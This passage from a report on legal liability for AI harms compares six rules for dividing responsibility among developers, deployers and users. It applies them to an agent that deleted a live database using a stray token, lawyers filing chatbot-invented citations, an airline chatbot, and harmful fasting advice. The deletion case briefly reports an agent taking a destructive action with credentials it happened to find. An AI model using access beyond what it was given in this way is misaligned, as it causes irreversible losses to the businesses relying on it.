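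### Control and the cheapest precaution

The simplest alternative to dividing responsibility by fault is to divide it by control, so that whoever could determine what the AI did should answer for it. Most people find this fair, because they don't want to pay for something they couldn't affect. It also explains why a business that switches off an agent's approval requests takes on more responsibility than one that reads each command.

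But several parties usually have some control over an agent. The user sets the goal, the deployer decides what the agent can access, and the developer shapes how it behaves. The rule offers no way to weigh these kinds of control against each other. It also rewards a business for giving up control, unless courts count the control it had before.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed an economic alternative, which assigns the cost of an accident to the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose a coding agent has 10,000 customers, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing $100,000 to a wrongful deletion. That makes ten losses a year, or $1 million. The developer could prevent eight of them with a confirmation step that costs $50,000 a year. The customers could prevent the same eight by reading every command, but this would take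 $200 of each customer's time, or $2 million in total.

The developer should pay here. Charging the customers would either change nothing or lead them to spend $2 million to prevent $800,000 of losses. But if the agent deleted live data because nobody had labelled it as live, the customer should pay. A customer can label a database in five minutes, while the developer may have no way to find out which one is live.

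Courts would have to estimate costs that each side has a reason to exaggerate. The best outcome may also require both sides to take precautions, but if the developer pays for every deletion, customers have less reason to label anything, even where a label would prevent one of the two remaining losses. A party that can prevent a harm cheaply doesn't necessarily deserve blame for it, so people may resent even an efficient result.

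### Voluntary and involuntary reliance

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses similar economic reasoning but starts by asking whether the injured person chose to rely on the AI. A client who replaces their lawyer with an AI has chosen to. A patient whose doctor uses AI to read a scan may not even know about it, and a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car had no say in the matter. (Herbosch calls anyone who chooses to rely on an AI a deployer, which includes many people who would be users in this report's terms.)

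If someone chooses to rely on an AI and harms only themselves, leaving the loss with them gives them a reason to be careful. If customers also knew exactly how well each AI worked, competition might push developers to improve their systems, since customers would buy the better ones. But developers can't predict every failure, so they can't give customers perfect information. Herbosch therefore favours strict liability for the developers of very complex systems, reduced when the person relying on the AI was careless.

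An involuntary victim should be able to claim from both the developer and whoever chose to use the AI. Making the patient or the cyclist bear the loss achieves nothing, because they can't take more care around an AI they don't know is there. Herbosch would not make the doctor strictly liable, though. The doctor's duty would depend on the circumstances and on what the developer had told them, and would rise with the doctor's ability to make an informed choice.

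This gives developers a good reason to explain their products' limits. It might also encourage them to send every customer a 200-page list of possible failures and then claim that the customer knew about them. Courts would have to ask whether the information was useful. For example, the warning "This agent may use any token it finds" would have helped PocketOS much more than "AI can make mistakes".

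### Answering for the AI as an employer would

If a company answers for its AI as it would for an employee, it takes on the AI's whole share of the fault. The best argument for this, which Schneier makes, is that companies shouldn't be able to reduce their liability by replacing people with AI.

Adding an employee's share of fault to the employer's can make the employer jointly liable. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania case about a human employee, the jury gave the employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64%, over the state's 60% threshold for joint liability. Similarly, in the first row of the table, the company goes from 40% to 55% when it takes over the AI's 15 points, and so crosses a 51% threshold.

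The main objection is that the deployer may have to pay for behaviour that only the developer can change. A restaurant that uses an AI to take bookings can switch suppliers or ask for a contract that covers its losses, but a small business may not know enough to choose another supplier or have the bargaining power to get such a contract.

### Colorado's relative-fault rule

Under a relative-fault rule, each party pays according to how badly it behaved. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* uses this rule to divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination lawsuits over important decisions that AI influenced, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027.

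Suppose an employer's hiring software unlawfully rejects an older applicant, who wins $100,000. The court finds the developer 60% at fault for poor testing and the employer 40% at fault for ignoring complaints, so the developer owes $60,000 and the employer owes $40,000. If the developer had sold the software only for planning warehouse shifts, it would owe nothing, because under this rule a developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for.

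The employee who clicked "reject" doesn't appear in this division, which makes it harder to use them as a moral crumple zone. The law doesn't create new joint liability, and it doesn't give the applicant a share of the fault unless existing law already allows that.

Colorado also generally stops developers and deployers from using a contract to pass on the cost of their own part in the discrimination. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, expect companies to negotiate these shares. Negotiation makes sense between two large companies, but a small employer buying standard software would probably have to accept the developer's terms.

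The rule is attractive because nobody pays for anyone else's carelessness, but fault is hard to measure, and an error of ten percentage points here would charge $10,000 to the wrong party. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the law on AI agents still has essential gaps, especially for model developers. Colorado's rule wouldn't fill many of them, because it covers only discrimination.

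The law's future is uncertain too. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged Colorado's earlier AI law in court. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or its replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. An applicant's own discrimination lawsuit might still go ahead, since the agreement concerns enforcement by the attorney general.

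### Joint liability for careless companies and users

Nguyen and colleagues want joint liability for companies and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. It would apply when two or more of them unintentionally cause a harm that cannot be divided. A company that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing under this rule, even if the user was too poor to pay.

The last row of the table best supports the proposal, because several liability leaves the victim with $30,000 of the $75,000 in compensation. The company is usually richer than the user and can buy insurance, whereas the victim may have had no part in the choice to use AI. The proposal also has precedents, since Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability for negligence but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

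This rule could make a company pay far more than its share. If the victim and the company are each 1% at fault and a bankrupt user is 98% at fault, the company owes $99,000, which could put a small developer out of business. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the rule might slow innovation but think stronger incentives for safety justify that risk. They may be right, though their experiment didn't test this.

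Jurors might also assign a little fault to a blameless company so that the victim gets paid. The experiment tested this with two stories in which the company hadn't contributed to the harm. Telling participants about joint liability raised the share who assigned the company some fault by an estimated 0.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from -6.4 to 7.5, so a moderate effect is still possible. The effect could also be larger in a real trial, where jurors would see the injured person.

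### Strict liability backed by insurance

Under strict liability, the developer pays for losses even if it was careful, and spreads the cost through its prices. Each year, ten of the 10,000 customers lose $100,000 each, so the losses total $1 million, or $100 per customer. With $20 added for the insurer's expenses, each customer would pay $120 a year, which most would probably prefer to risking a $100,000 loss.

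The developer also has a reason to prevent accidents if its insurer lowers the premium for doing so. The confirmation step would cut expected losses from $1 million to $200,000, so a developer whose premium fell accordingly would be willing to spend $50,000 on it. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, the developer would not have this reason to add the step.

Herbosch points out that an AI may benefit people who don't pay for it. Suppose an AI that reads scans prevents $3 million of harm to patients each year and causes $1 million of harm. The hospital and the developer together make $800,000 a year from it. If they had to pay for all the harm, they would lose $200,000 a year and might withdraw the AI, although patients are much better off with it.

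Herbosch suggests that society could bear part of the cost through insurance schemes or government subsidies. If a public fund paid $300,000 of the compensation, the hospital and the developer would still make $100,000, and the injured patients would be fully compensated. But the developer would have slightly less reason to prevent accidents. Someone would also have to estimate the benefits, which developers would have an incentive to overstate.

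### When several agents act together

Most of these rules assume that a court can find out what each party's AI did. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan argues that this will often be impossible when one agent hands work to others.

Suppose a business asks an agent built by company X to pay its suppliers. X's agent chooses a document-reading agent built by company Y, which passes the account numbers to a payment agent built by company Z. A $100,000 payment goes to a stranger. Y's agent may have misread the invoice, or Z's may have changed the account number. Nobody at any of the companies chose this combination of agents, and the business may not know that Y and Z were involved.

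Without a record of what passed between the agents, the victim can't show who was at fault. Under several liability, X, Y and Z could each blame the others, and the victim might recover nothing. Joint liability helps only if the victim can prove fault against at least one of them. Product liability has a similar problem, because its rules on components assume that a manufacturer picks the parts in advance.

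Srinivasan proposes that regulators require three things:

- a log of every handoff, recording which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer
- a standard way to verify which developer each agent belongs to
- rules on how to divide liability when agents combine without a person's approval

One option for the last of these is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. This is attractive because X is well placed to keep the log and would need it to prove that Y or Z made the mistake. Logs have drawbacks, including the risk of exposing the confidential documents they record. They are also better evidence of cause than of fault. X might use a log to prove that Y's agent misread a smudged invoice without showing that Y had been careless.

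### Four cases

The table applies the six rules to the PocketOS deletion, the lawyers who filed invented citations, Air Canada's chatbot, and someone who is harmed by following health advice. In the first case, the victim is a car rental firm that used PocketOS. This assumes the law lets the firm claim for a purely financial loss. In the second case, the victim is the lawyers' client.

| Rule | Deleted database | Invented citations | Airline chatbot | Health advice |
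|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | PocketOS, Railway and the agent's developers | The lawyers | The airline | The user and the developer |
| Cheapest cost avoider | Probably Railway | The lawyers | The airline | Depends on how easy the error was to spot |
| Employer | PocketOS | The law firm | The airline | The developer, if it runs the chatbot |
| Relative fault | Divided between several companies | Almost all on the lawyers | Mostly or entirely the airline | Divided between the user and the developer |
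| Joint liability | Any careless deployer or developer might pay the full amount | The lawyers | The airline | Same as relative fault |
| Strict liability with insurance | The agent's developers | The AI's developer | The airline or its supplier | The developer, less a share for the user's carelessness |

The rules give nearly the same result for the airline. If 50,000 passengers each took five minutes to check the chatbot's answers against the airline's other pages, that would take more than 4,000 hours in total, far longer than the airline would need to correct the chatbot. The size of the payment could still depend on the rule. If the tribunal had found Jake Moffatt 20% at fault for not reading the linked page, comparative negligence would have reduced the C$650.88 in damages to about C$521, and contributory negligence would have reduced them to nothing.

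Nearly all the rules give the same result for the lawyers too, since a lawyer can look up a case in minutes. Strict liability is the exception, because it would let the client claim from the AI's developer even though the lawyers could easily have caught the error. Herbosch's version would at least stop the lawyers from claiming for their own losses.

The rules differ most in their results for the deleted database. Railway could apparently have prevented the outage at the lowest cost, by giving its programming interface the same 48-hour delay as its website. But Railway wasn't the agent's employer in any sense, and the joint-liability proposal covers only those who deployed or used the AI, which Railway did not. If the rental firm sued under the employer rule, PocketOS would pay first and could then try to recover some of the money from Railway.

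The health case is different because the user is also the victim. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a quick way to lose weight, follows its fasting plan and ends up in hospital with a $100,000 bill. If they are 60% at fault, they recover $40,000 from the developer under ordinary comparative negligence, but nothing in a state that bars claims by people who are at least 50% at fault. Joint liability doesn't change either amount, since there is only one defendant.

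How the loss should be divided depends heavily on what the person knew. Fasting can be dangerous for someone with a kidney condition. If a person with this condition reads the chatbot's advice to see a doctor first and ignores it, they should bear most of the loss. The developer should bear more if the chatbot gave no warning and the person didn't know that fasting could hurt them.

### When it is fair to charge the user

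The lawyers are easy to blame because they could have known that the AI might invent a case, could have checked cheaply, and could have kept the document out of court. These facts suggest three conditions for charging a user with a share of the loss:

1. The user could have known that the AI might make this kind of error.
2. The user could have checked for the error, or guarded against it, at a reasonable cost.
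3. The user could have stopped the harm, either at the time or by an earlier choice.

Each condition comes from one of the rules. Fault usually requires that a person could have foreseen the danger. The limit on what checking may cost comes from the cheapest-cost rule, and the condition that the person had the power to stop the harm comes from the control rule.

All three seem necessary. A user can't reasonably guard against a danger that nobody could have told them about. A nurse who can't read a microscope image has no practical way to check the AI's diagnosis. An employee who notices a wrong account number isn't to blame for the payment if the system sends it before they can object, unless they set the system up that way.

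The word "could" matters in the first condition because without it, users would gain by staying ignorant. Whether a cost is reasonable also depends on everyone's losses, not just the user's. Suppose 5% of AI-written legal briefs contain an invented case, looking up the citations finds 95% of these errors, and each error costs the client and the lawyer a combined $20,000. Checking a brief therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 0.95 × $20,000 = $950. If the check takes an hour of a lawyer's time at $300, the lawyer should do it, even if the client would bear most of the loss.

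The second and third conditions also exclude supervision that exists only on paper. The Colorado General Assembly similarly defines meaningful human review as requiring a trained reviewer who has the authority to override a decision, considers the relevant primary evidence and does not "default to the system output". If an employer makes such a review impossible, the employer should bear most of the responsibility.

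PocketOS probably meets the conditions, though less clearly than the lawyers do. The risk of leaving powerful credentials near an agent was foreseeable, and someone could have fairly easily searched the code for stray tokens and removed them beforehand. Railway meets the conditions at least as well, because it knew what its tokens allowed and could have added the delay.

If the conditions are met, it is therefore fair for a user to pay something, but not necessarily everything. The conditions also don't limit what a business owes an outsider. A company might have to compensate a customer under the employer rule even though none of its staff did anything wrong. The conditions matter more when the company then decides whether to blame an employee or asks a developer to share the cost.

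If no one meets the conditions, a rule based on fault leaves the loss with the victim. This will happen more often as AI becomes reliable enough that many checks aren't worth doing. These uncompensated losses are the best reason to have strict liability or insurance for harm to outsiders, even for someone who would rather divide most losses by fault.

### Whether the user's label adds anything

None of the three conditions depends on whether the user calls the AI a tool, so the label can matter only as evidence of whether the first is met. That evidence was more useful in 2023, when a lawyer might honestly not have known that chatbots invent cases. Today a lawyer could easily find this out, so the first condition is met whatever they call the AI.

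A specific admission should count for more. Someone who writes "I know this chatbot gets kidney problems wrong" and then follows its fasting plan despite having a kidney condition has a weaker claim against the developer. The claim is weaker because they knew of the danger, so it would be just as weak if they had called the chatbot their doctor.

Letting the user's words affect an outsider is harder to justify. Suppose a jury hears that the user called the AI "just a tool" and moves five points of fault from the company to the user, changing the split from 10/55/35 to 10/50/40. If everyone can pay, the victim still receives $90,000. If the user can't pay, the victim receives $50,000 instead of $55,000 under several liability, or $50,000 instead of $90,000 in a state with a 51% threshold for joint liability. In that state, the victim would lose $40,000 because of a remark that they may never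 have heard and that didn't change what the company did.
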